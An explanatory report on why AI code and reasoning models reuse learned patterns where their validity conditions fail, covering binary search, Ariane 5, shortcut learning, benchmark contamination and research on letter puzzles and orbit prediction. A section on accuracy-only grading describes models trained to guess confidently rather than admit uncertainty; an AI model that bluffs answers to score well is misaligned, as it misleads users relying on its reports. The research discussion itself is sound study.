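# Pattern reuse without understanding in AI code generation and reasoning

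## Patterns and the conditions that make them valid

Binary search is a standard method for finding a value in a sorted list. It looks at the middle element, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the value, and repeats this on the remaining half. The list must be sorted, because otherwise the discarded half may contain the value. Most reusable methods in programming and mathematics depend on similar conditions. AI systems that write code and solve problems learn such methods from examples, and they sometimes apply a method where its conditions don't hold. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and what it reveals.

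### A search that runs cleanly and fails

A short version of binary search in the programming language Python looks like this:

```python
def find(items, target):
    low, high = 0, len(items) - 1
    while low <= high:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if items[mid] == target:
            return mid
        if items[mid] < target:
            low = mid + 1
        else:
            high = mid - 1
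    return -1
```

Suppose a program uses this function to look for 1 in the unsorted list [7, 1, 5, 9, 3]. Python counts positions from 0, so `low` starts at 0 and `high` at 4. The middle position, 2, holds 5. Since 5 is greater than 1, the function discards positions 2 to 4 by setting `high` to 1. The middle of positions 0 and 1, rounded down, is position 0, which holds 7. Since 7 is also greater than 1, `high` drops to −1, the loop ends, and the function returns −1, meaning "not found", without checking position 1, which holds the value.

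No error message appears. The function finds 5 and 9 in this list but misses 7, 1 and 3, so a programmer who tried it with 9 would see it work. In the sorted list [1, 3, 5, 7, 9], it finds all five values.

Binary search is a *pattern*, meaning a reusable method learned from examples, such as a code idiom, algorithm, formula or line of argument. A *validity condition* is something that must be true of the situation for the pattern to give a correct result. A *misapplied pattern* is a pattern used where one of its validity conditions does not hold.

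Programmers have an older word for nearly the same idea, *precondition*, which means a statement that must be true just before a piece of code runs. In a notation that goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare in 1969, {P} C {Q} means that if P is true beforehand and the command C runs to its end, Q is true afterwards. For binary search, P includes "the list is in ascending order", and Q is "the result is the position of the target, or −1 if the target is absent". If P is false, Q may be false too. OpenJDK's *javadoc for java.util.Arrays.binarySearch … is unclear* (1999), a bug report, quotes the Java documentation's warning that for an unsorted array "the results are undefined". The function could check the order itself, but reading the whole list would take more time than the search saves, so the caller is responsible for the check.

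Whether a pattern is valid can depend on where it is used as well as on the pattern itself, and even careful authors can miss such conditions. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a fault in the binary search he had written for Java's standard library. To compute the middle position, the code adds `low` and `high`, but an ordinary Java integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1 (about 2.1 billion). With an array of about a billion elements or more, the sum can pass that limit and wrap round to a negative number, which stops the program with an error. Jon Bentley had proved the same algorithm correct and tested it in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, yet the fault went unnoticed for two decades. In Python, the same line cannot overflow this way because integers grow as needed.

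### The same failure in people

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to navigation software that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5's early trajectory had a much higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4's, and the number exceeded that limit. The navigation unit then shut down, as its specification required for any such error. The back-up unit ran identical software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The routine served no purpose after lift-off,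 but it kept running because of an Ariane 4 requirement that did not apply to Ariane 5.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that caused the failure, because they believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin kept the values in range. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check that belief, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. The Board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits, in effect a list of validity conditions. The engineers knew the software well but failed to check one assumption against the new rocket, so misapplying a pattern does not always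 imply a lack of understanding.

Cargo cult programming is closer to reuse without understanding. The term, which entered a well-known glossary of programmers' slang in 1991, refers to including code as a ritual when it serves no real purpose. A typical example is code that deletes objects from memory in a language that does so automatically. The physicist Richard Feynman had earlier used "cargo cult science" for research that copies the outward form of science. He took the name from Melanesian movements whose followers, in his telling, built runways and wooden headphones to bring back wartime supply planes. (Anthropologists increasingly avoid the term because it misrepresents Melanesian beliefs.) Because cargo cult code often does no harm, a program's correct result does not prove that its author knew which lines mattered.

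In experiments published in 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins observed people forming a habit of reusing one solution. He asked them to measure out an amount of water with three jars, A, B and C. The practice problems could all be solved by filling B, then pouring out enough water to fill A once and C twice. *Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012) lists a set of jar sizes adapted partly from his. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a goal of 100, the formula B − A − 2C works. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a goal of 18, it still works, but A + C is simpler. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a goal of 6, the formula gives 9, and the correct solution is A − C.

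Most of Luchins's practised subjects used the long formula even where a short one would have worked, while nearly everyone in a control group without the practice used the short one. The long formula still solved those problems, so using it was only inefficient. Problems that the formula cannot solve are a better test of misapplication, and many people failed those too. In one comparison with schoolchildren, 58% failed such a problem under ordinary conditions, and 97% failed when the experimenters added time pressure and told the children that the results would affect their grades. Psychologists call this persistence with a familiar method the *Einstellung effect*, from a German word for attitude or setting. It does not always come from a failure to look for alternatives. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a paper on learned habits in attention deficit/hyperactivity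 disorder, reports that people who think aloud while solving jar problems keep starting with the wrong jar even as they search for another solution.

### How a language model comes to write code

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a text, it produces a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The training data are very large collections of text, mostly from the internet, and include a great deal of program code. At each point in a text, the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely. To produce new text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds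 it to the end and repeats.

A model writes programs the same way it writes other text. This procedure does not run the finished program or inspect the data it will receive. If a model writes a binary search only where the list is sorted, that is because training made its output depend on whether the list is sorted.

Developers then train the model further on examples of good responses to instructions and on human ratings of its output. A *reasoning model* has had additional training to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps let it consider whether the list is sorted, but it may not do so. A *coding agent* is a language model that edits files, runs programs and reads the results over many steps. It can find mistakes that a model writing in one pass cannot. However, the search above ends without an error, so running it helps only if the agent searches for a value such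 as 1 and knows what the result should be. Researchers often score models on programming tasks by *pass@1*, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt.

Such scores can mislead when test problems or their solutions are already in the training data, which is called *contamination*. Keller and Eisenmann give an example from psychology. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, reached human level on published tests of whether someone can keep track of another person's false beliefs, but critics noted that it had probably seen those tests in training. In another study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new problems of the same type, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. New problems guard against remembered answers but may still closely resemble the old ones. A stronger requirement is that problems be *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the examples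 the model was trained on.

### Recall, reuse and inability

People who say that a model "just repeats patterns" may mean different things. Suppose a model is asked to write a function that finds a customer number in a sorted list. It may reproduce a function from its training data word for word. This is *verbatim recall*, and Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite several studies which suggest that language models do it. Or the model may write its own binary search, fitted to the customer records. This is *sensible reuse*, a normal part of programming and not a fault. If the list is unsorted and the model still writes a binary search, it misapplies the pattern, because binary search requires a sorted list. Being unable to write a working search for any list is *plain inability*, and it doesn't show whether the model checks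 conditions.

A single answer rarely shows which of these has happened, but two kinds of edit to the task can help. A *meaning-preserving edit* changes wording, names or layout without changing the correct answer, such as replacing "customer number" with "invoice number". A *meaning-changing edit* is small and leaves the task looking familiar, but makes the old answer wrong. For example, changing "ascending order" to "descending order" alters only a few letters, but the function printed above then fails to find 1 in [9, 7, 5, 3, 1]. The kind of edit depends on whether it affects a validity condition of the old answer, not on its size. A plain search that reads the list from start to end would still work after the change to descending order, because it doesn't depend on the list's order.

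A *twin pair* is two versions of a problem that differ in a single condition, both given to the same model. The table shows what one would expect from each kind of behaviour in its pure form.

| Behaviour | Original problem | After a meaning-preserving edit | After a meaning-changing edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | right | often wrong | wrong |
| Sensible reuse | right | right | right |
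| Reuse without checking the condition | right | right | wrong |
| Plain inability | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Verbatim recall and unchecked reuse can both lead to *reversion*, in which a model answers a changed problem with the answer that was right for the original. Experimenters can count how often this happens, and they can separate the two causes by editing a problem without changing its meaning. Real results are less clear-cut than the table because one model can behave differently from task to task, and the changed problem may be harder than the original. A model that treats every problem as suspect can make the opposite mistake. It may fail to use binary search on a list that is sorted, or may reject a sound problem as flawed, which is a *false alarm*.

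### What "understanding" requires

Whether a misapplied pattern shows a lack of understanding depends on what understanding is. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a 2022 survey in which 480 language-processing researchers split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial way. Part of the disagreement is about what the word means. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accounts that base understanding on a system's abilities from accounts that base it on the system's internal model of the world, and a machine can satisfy one without the other.

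On an ability account, a system understands a domain if it handles the domain's questions well. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes such a framework, with adjustable questions, answers and explanations. However, a good score on a fixed set of questions is weak evidence of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test of argument comprehension on which BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the answer options helped predict the correct one. When they altered the data to remove such clues, BERT did little better than random guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, likewise report that models can correctly answer the key questions about a concept without understanding it.

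The test used in the rest of this report is therefore whether a system behaves correctly when conditions change. A system passes to the extent that it uses a pattern only where the pattern's validity conditions hold. This is the property that matters to people who rely on the code, and outsiders can test for it without access to the model's internals.

People who define understanding as having an internal model find this test incomplete. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) requires a mental model that is sensitive to the structure of a domain and helps to predict and compress its data. Success on hard, previously unseen cases is only an indicator of such a model. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to its target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks current deep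 learning systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

The classic objection to judging by behaviour is the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment, now known as "Blockhead", about a machine that appears intelligent only because it looks up every response in an enormous table. Testing under changed conditions weakens the objection, since the table would need an entry for every variant, but no finite test can rule out such a machine. Beckmann and Queloz prefer to look inside the network. They argue that crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in one model, and that the useful question is which of them produces the output on a given task.

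Failures can also be misleading. Keller and Eisenmann discuss an experiment in which a bag's label is false but the bag is transparent, so a person can see what it contains. GPT-3.5, an older model, often answered as if the person had been deceived. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the problem stated outright what a transparent bag lets a person see. The errors apparently came from missing what the person could see, not from losing track of what the person believed. Similarly, a model that misapplies binary search may have learned that the list must be sorted but failed to detect that this one isn't.

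A third view holds that neither behaviour nor internal structure is enough for understanding. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this position partly to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. On this view, symbols get their meaning from perception or contact with the physical and social world. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle", which a model can use without ever having felt one. Someone with this view can accept every result of a test with changed conditions and still deny that the model understands the code it writes, because the test uses only text. Keller and Eisenmann reply to a related argument, that predicting the next token is too simple a goal to produce anything like cognition. They point out that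 simple goals such as survival and reproduction led, through evolution, to social bonds and the defence of territory.

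## Why training can teach a pattern without its conditions

Suppose a model learns from 10,000 examples of code that runs a binary search on a sorted list. The rules "write a binary search" and "write a binary search only if the list is sorted" fit these examples equally well. Training makes the observed text more likely, and both rules lead to the same text, so the examples give no reason to prefer the second rule. If ten of the lists are instead unsorted and the code for them uses a linear search, the first rule fails on only one example in a thousand.

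This is an identification problem, meaning that the data do not determine which rule a learner should adopt. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a paper on learning theory, notes that several rules can share the lowest error on the training data, and that minimising this error does not determine which of them the learner adopts.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of the same kind correctly, but when stars and moons appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. They call a rule a *shortcut* if it works on data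 like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from them.

At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Researchers usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then contain the same regularities, so the test can't separate the three rules. Similarly, a model can get full marks on a programming benchmark in which every list is sorted without taking order into account. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. The network's design does matter, since a convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position in a picture, could not have used location in this way.

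Exact computations have shortcuts too. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied simple machines that update an internal state with each symbol they receive. One such machine flips a bit at each 1 to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has far fewer layers than a long input has symbols, so it can't use a separate layer for each update. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can still reproduce any of these machines exactly, with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. One layer is enough for the odd-or-even machine, because it can add up all the 1s at once and then compute whether the total is odd.

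That method is valid, but the trained networks learned it only in part. On sequences of 100 symbols, the best networks scored above 99% for all 19 machines. Accuracy on the odd-or-even task fell when the researchers changed the proportion of 1s or used longer sequences. The networks had probably learned which totals are odd only for totals that were common in training, so their version of the method was reliable only for those totals, while the correct method works for any total. Transformers that had a built-in bias toward recent symbols and were trained to write out each intermediate state kept perfect accuracy.

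### The pull of familiar text

Even a model that has learned a condition may give it too little weight. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that because language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text, they should do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. For example, multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 is common online because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 has no special use. Given the number 328, GPT-4 did the first calculation correctly (622.4) but answered 457.6 for the second instead of 490.2. It also decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

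The explanation uses Bayes' rule. To find the most probable output for a given input, one can look for the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a candidate output accounts for the input, and the second measures how common that output is in general. Only one message fits a given cipher text, so the second factor should not matter. But a model estimates the first factor imperfectly, so several candidates remain plausible and the more common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues suppose only that a model behaves like a system that calculates the two factors, not that it actually calculates them.

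Similar arithmetic applies to a well-known question with one word altered. Suppose that 999 people mean to ask the familiar version for every one who means to ask the changed version. Everyone who means the changed version types the altered word. Of those who mean the familiar version, one in 100 types the altered word by mistake. The word therefore favours the changed version by 100 to 1. Combining the two gives the odds that the writer meant the familiar version:

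(999 / 1) × (1 / 100) = 9.99, or about 10 to 1.

Counting people gives the same result. Among 100,000 writers, 99,900 mean the familiar question, and 999 of them type the altered word by mistake. The other 100 mean the changed question and type the altered word on purpose. So 999 of the 1,099 people who type the altered word, or 91%, want the answer to the familiar question.

A model that weighed the evidence in this way would override the prompt's wording. If a test writer had changed the word deliberately, its answer would count as a reversion. But with ordinary users it would be right about ten times out of eleven, so the override can be reasonable if prompts often contain slips. People interpret speech in much the same way. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes comprehension as weighing how likely a slip is against how plausible the message is. In *Do large language models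 resemble humans in language use?* (2023), researchers gave an early version of ChatGPT implausible sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asked whether the daughter had received something. For sentences of this form, it chose the sensible reading over the literal one 92% of the time.

The conclusion depends heavily on how often writers type the altered word by mistake. If only one in 10,000 did, the odds would be about 10 to 1 in favour of the changed version. A second, independent clue of the same strength, such as a sentence pointing out the change, would have the same effect. *A model of rational interlocutors* also lets the error rate depend on who is speaking. A model that assumed the same rate for everyone would wrongly correct a carefully reviewed software specification. Knowing the most probable meaning is also not enough to choose the best response, because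 a model can say which version it is answering or ask which one was meant. This reasoning does not excuse the errors on ciphers and sums, where the input was correct and the instructions were clear.

Training a model for reasoning makes it rely less on familiar text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did almost as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones, though the gap returned when they made the tasks harder. Its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging on ciphers from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these figures are out of date. The theory predicts a difference between easy and hard cases only where a model still makes mistakes.

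### What accuracy-only grading rewards

When the condition for a pattern doesn't hold, the right response is sometimes to object, or to admit that the problem has no answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that common grading schemes discourage such responses. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero.

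Of ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine used this kind of right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which scores a proposed change to real software by whether it passes a set of tests. Kalai and colleagues would instead state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

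p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and a model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average by answering.

Right-or-wrong grading creates only a limited incentive to misapply patterns. If a changed problem has its own correct answer, the misapplied pattern is marked wrong like any other mistake. The damage comes from problems that have no answer, and from tests that leave such problems out, because a model can never earn a point on those tests by objecting to a question.

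Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested this effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open models on competition mathematics with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. Every problem had an answer, so "I don't know" never earned a reward. The models then refused at most 2% of a set of unanswerable problems, although the prompts invited them to say when they didn't know. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, three of the models refused 73% to 90% of the same set. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed. On ordinary problems, accuracy fell by at most 5 percentage points on four test sets and by up to 10 on a fifth, which had only 40 problems.

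The habit of always answering thus came largely from what training rewarded, and a modest change to the training reversed it in most of these models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### When training favours the general rule

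There are also good theoretical reasons to expect the opposite outcome, in which a model learns the pattern together with its conditions. The clearest account of when to expect which comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training data in as few bits as possible. A rule has a fixed cost, L, the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself. It also has a cost per example, D, the extra bits needed to correct its predictions. With N examples, the total is L + N × D. A shortcut has a small L and a larger D, while the general rule has a larger L and a smaller D. The general rule becomes the cheaper description once N exceeds

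(L of general rule − L of shortcut) / (D of shortcut − D of general rule).

Suppose, using invented numbers for the binary search case, that checking the order adds 2,000 bits to the rule and saves an average of 0.01 bits per example. The savings would offset the added bits after 200,000 examples. If unsorted lists were ten times as common and the saving rose to 0.1 bits, 20,000 examples would be enough. If the data contained no unsorted lists, the check would save nothing and no amount of data would offset the added bits, which is the identification problem again.

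Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour gave a simple but unreliable clue. They predicted how much data a network would need before it switched from one feature to another, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed switching points. The theory also predicts an upper limit on how much data helps, which the experiments confirmed. Some pictures carried small watermarks that revealed their source and so helped to predict the label. With enough data, networks switched from using the digit's shape to using the watermarks, which would mislead them on pictures from a new source. A code model could similarly learn that exercises written in a certain textbook style always have sorted lists.

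The kind of variety in the data matters as well as the amount. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) proves that models that control robots learn shortcuts when each part of a dataset has little variety and the parts differ greatly from one another. If unsorted lists appeared only in lessons about unsorted lists, a code model could rely on the style of the lesson and ignore the list.

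Limited capacity is a less dependable safeguard. Training pushes a network too small to memorise every example towards a compact rule, but a shortcut is compact too. Chou and Hoang trained networks on data where a shortcut was right for 90% of the examples (*When Data Imbalance Helps*, 2026). Two-layer networks learned the true rule in up to 77% of runs, compared with at most 3% for one-layer networks. Spare capacity can also let a network learn a rule and its exceptions together. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová worked out when this is possible for data in which most labels follow a rule and the rest are random (*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, 2026).

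Rewarding only correct results can still favour a general method. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, analysed a task in which a model sees two separate chains of linked points and must name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. Following the links forward earns a nearly perfect reward, but so does moving back and forth along the chain until reaching the end. They proved that if enough training examples start near the end, a simple transformer learns to follow the links forward, and the method then works on longer chains. If all the examples are long, even exponentially long training leaves the model almost unchanged.

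The same researchers found a similar effect in a real language model with 3 billion parameters, which they trained to solve systems of arithmetic equations. Its accuracy on the hardest problems was 52.9% when it trained only on those problems and 96.2% when it trained on a mixture of easy and hard ones. Accuracy was still 91.6% when the mixture left out the hardest third of the difficulty levels.

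The theorem applies only to a single-layer network under strong assumptions, and it covers longer problems, not problems where the method stops being valid. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that fine-tuned models given an unfamiliar premise tended to ignore it and fall back on memorised knowledge. In programming, a reward for working code can teach a condition only if some tests violate that condition and the code fails them as a result. The binary search function from the previous section would pass every test on a sorted list and some tests on an unsorted one.

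### Why theory cannot settle the case of a particular model

Outsiders seldom have the facts needed to apply these arguments to a particular model, such as how often a condition failed in the training data and what the tests behind the rewards contained. Marty and colleagues could predict the switching points because they had built the dataset and could measure the cost of each feature. They also assumed that features separate cleanly, which may not be true in real programming tasks. Without measurements like theirs, the theory is consistent with both a model that checks conditions and one that doesn't.

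A neural network's preference for simple rules can vary with its design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing only the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, shifted which features the network relied on, so results for one design may not apply to another.

Researchers cannot determine from theory why a model gave a particular wrong answer. A model that writes a binary search for an unsorted list may never have learned that binary search requires a sorted one, may have treated the word "unsorted" as a slip, or may have learned that training does not reward objections. More examples with unsorted lists would address the first cause, and a clearer prompt might be enough for the second, but the third requires changing what the training rewards.

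## Models trained on known rules and measurements inside networks

Researchers can avoid guessing about a model's training data in two ways. They can generate the data themselves from known rules and test the model on cases they left out, or they can examine the calculations inside a network as it produces an answer.

### Letter puzzles with known rules

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models on two operations on short strings of letters. *Substitution* replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z, so APPL becomes NCCY. *Shift* moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each training example applied two operations in a row and included the intermediate string before the answer, as a *chain of thought* (written working). For substitution and then shift on APPL, the chain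 of thought is NCCY and the answer is CCYN.

The models scored 100% when the test used pairs of operations from training. The researchers then held one pair back. Models trained on substitution–shift, shift–substitution and shift–shift got both the working and the answer right in only 0.01% of cases when they had to perform substitution twice. They scored zero when the test included an operation that was missing from the training data, but that result is not very informative, because nobody could know which operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for.

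The errors on the held-back pair are more informative, because the models' working was always right but their answers were almost always wrong. Given APPL, a model should write NCCY and then substitute again, which gives APPL. The models instead misapplied the most similar pair from training, substitution and then shift, which gives CCYN. The few correct answers came from strings such as ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (about 0.006%) have this property, so coincidence is enough to explain the score.

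The training data help explain the mistake, because shift came next in every example that began with substitution. The rules "after substitution, shift" and "do what the second instruction says" therefore fitted those examples equally well, which is the identification problem again. When the researchers trained the models further with a very small proportion of the missing data (a ratio of 0.00015), accuracy rose quickly. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that models need examples close to the test. One would also expect this result if the models could already perform both operations and lacked only evidence that the second instruction mattered.

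In another test, models trained only to do a substitution followed by a shift had to do the shift first. They gave the right answer every time, but their working was always wrong. They still did the substitution first, writing NCCY as the intermediate string instead of PPLA, and reached the correct answer, CCYN, because the order of these two operations does not affect the result. When the researchers replaced substitution with reversing the string, where the order does matter, every answer was wrong too.

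Changing the length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings got nothing right with two, three, five or six letters, and they often added or dropped letters to reach the familiar length. Models trained only on two-step problems failed on one-step and three-step problems. To test changes of format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more symbols, and insertions usually lowered it the most.

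Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it says that

test error ≤ training error + 2B × Δ,

where B is the largest possible error on one example and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the test data differ from the training data. This is an upper limit, not a forecast. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the limit is at least B and tells us nothing. A program that solves every problem correctly also satisfies the inequality, whatever the value of Δ. The case for a "mirage" therefore depends on the experiments.

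### Whether larger models behave the same way

In a blog post, Sean Goedecke criticised the study and noted that its model had only about 600,000 parameters. A network that small may not behave like one with many billions, which is trained on far more varied text and may have learned more general ways to follow instructions.

The current version of the paper partly addresses this objection by reporting similar failures in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in two existing language models fine-tuned on the letter puzzles. On new combinations of familiar operations, Llama 3 8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. Both scored 100% on two-step problems and almost nothing on one-step or three-step problems. However, fine-tuning on such narrow data may itself teach a model to apply a fixed template. The results don't show how the models would have done if the operations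 had been clearly explained in a prompt instead.

The researchers also gave an example from ordinary use, in which someone asked a Google Gemini model whether the United States was founded in a leap year. The model correctly reasoned that 1776 was a leap year because it is divisible by 4 and is not a century year, but then concluded that it was a normal year. A journalist tried the question on other models for The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash got the leap year wrong. A single question can't establish an error rate, but these results show that not all models make this mistake.

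Changing the training method can also produce models that combine familiar operations in new ways. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used 24 string operations, nested to various depths. Models trained on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning did substantially better on new combinations than models trained on worked examples alone. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than in training and with new forms of expression, though some forms remained difficult.

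In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. On unseen combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity, its share of fully correct programs rose from almost zero to 60–70%, so failure on new combinations is not a fixed property of language models. The share stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. *OMEGA* (2025) found much weaker transfer in mathematics, where a 7-billion-parameter model often scored above 69% on separate skills but struggled to combine them. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that the tasks explain the difference, because a programmer can often combine two simulations by merging their code, while a mathematical problem may require a new line of reasoning.

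### Orbits and the law of gravity

A model can make nearly perfect predictions with a method that fails on related questions. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict a planet's position. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. His law also applies to many problems that don't involve orbits.

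Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained on orbits would learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions match the true values, and 1 is a perfect match.)

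They then trained the network further on a small number of true forces and had it predict the rest. If it had learned Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. The researchers also used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits data, to summarise its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

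As a check, the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples, which showed that it could find the law when the predictions followed it. The comparison was not quite even, since the transformer had to work out the masses and velocities from positions. The strange formulas summarise the transformer's bad predictions and are not rules that anyone found inside the network. They also reflect the few functions available to the search, including sine and cosine.

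Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure largely to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by a separate symbol. The network had to learn from the data which intervals were neighbours, and learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could not compute a force that depends on distance. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead entered coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training inputs, which made the network less sensitive to its own small errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

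Researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the internal activity of a network given 100 past positions with an R² of about 0.998, but the R² for the forces was only about 0.9. For a network given two past positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the forces and 0.9 for the ellipse. The first network resembled Kepler's account and the second Newton's. The first network also made more accurate long-range predictions.

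Fitting an ellipse is valid when only one body pulls significantly on the planet. The training data in both studies always met this condition, because the simulations left out the planets' pull on one another. Training on this data therefore did not favor networks that compute forces over networks that fit ellipses. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that only a network that represents forces would work in situations far outside its training.

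Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and ten force values and had to fill in the other values. Most results were poor. Because the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, the test measured whether the models would recognise the law from a few numbers, not whether they could apply it when asked.

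### A partial model of a game board

The result was more favourable for the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares, and each move can change the colour of pieces already there. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on lists of moves from 20 million games. The training data did not include the board. The next move that the transformer rated most likely was legal 99.9% of the time.

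When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. The network had recovered enough of the board to choose a legal move, which was all its training required.

This partial knowledge still helped with other tasks. The researchers trained the transformer further to predict which player had more pieces, and it was right 95.6% of the time. An identical network without the earlier training on moves reached 75.4%. The new task depends on the board rather than on which moves are legal, so the network had learned more than a list of legal moves.

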